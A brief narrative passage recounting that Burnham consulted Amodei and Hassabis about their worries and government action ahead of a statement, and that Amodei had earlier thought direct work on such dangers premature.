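Two days before his statement, Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis to ask how worried they were and what governments should do. Ten years earlier, Amodei had thought it was too early to work directly on such dangers.
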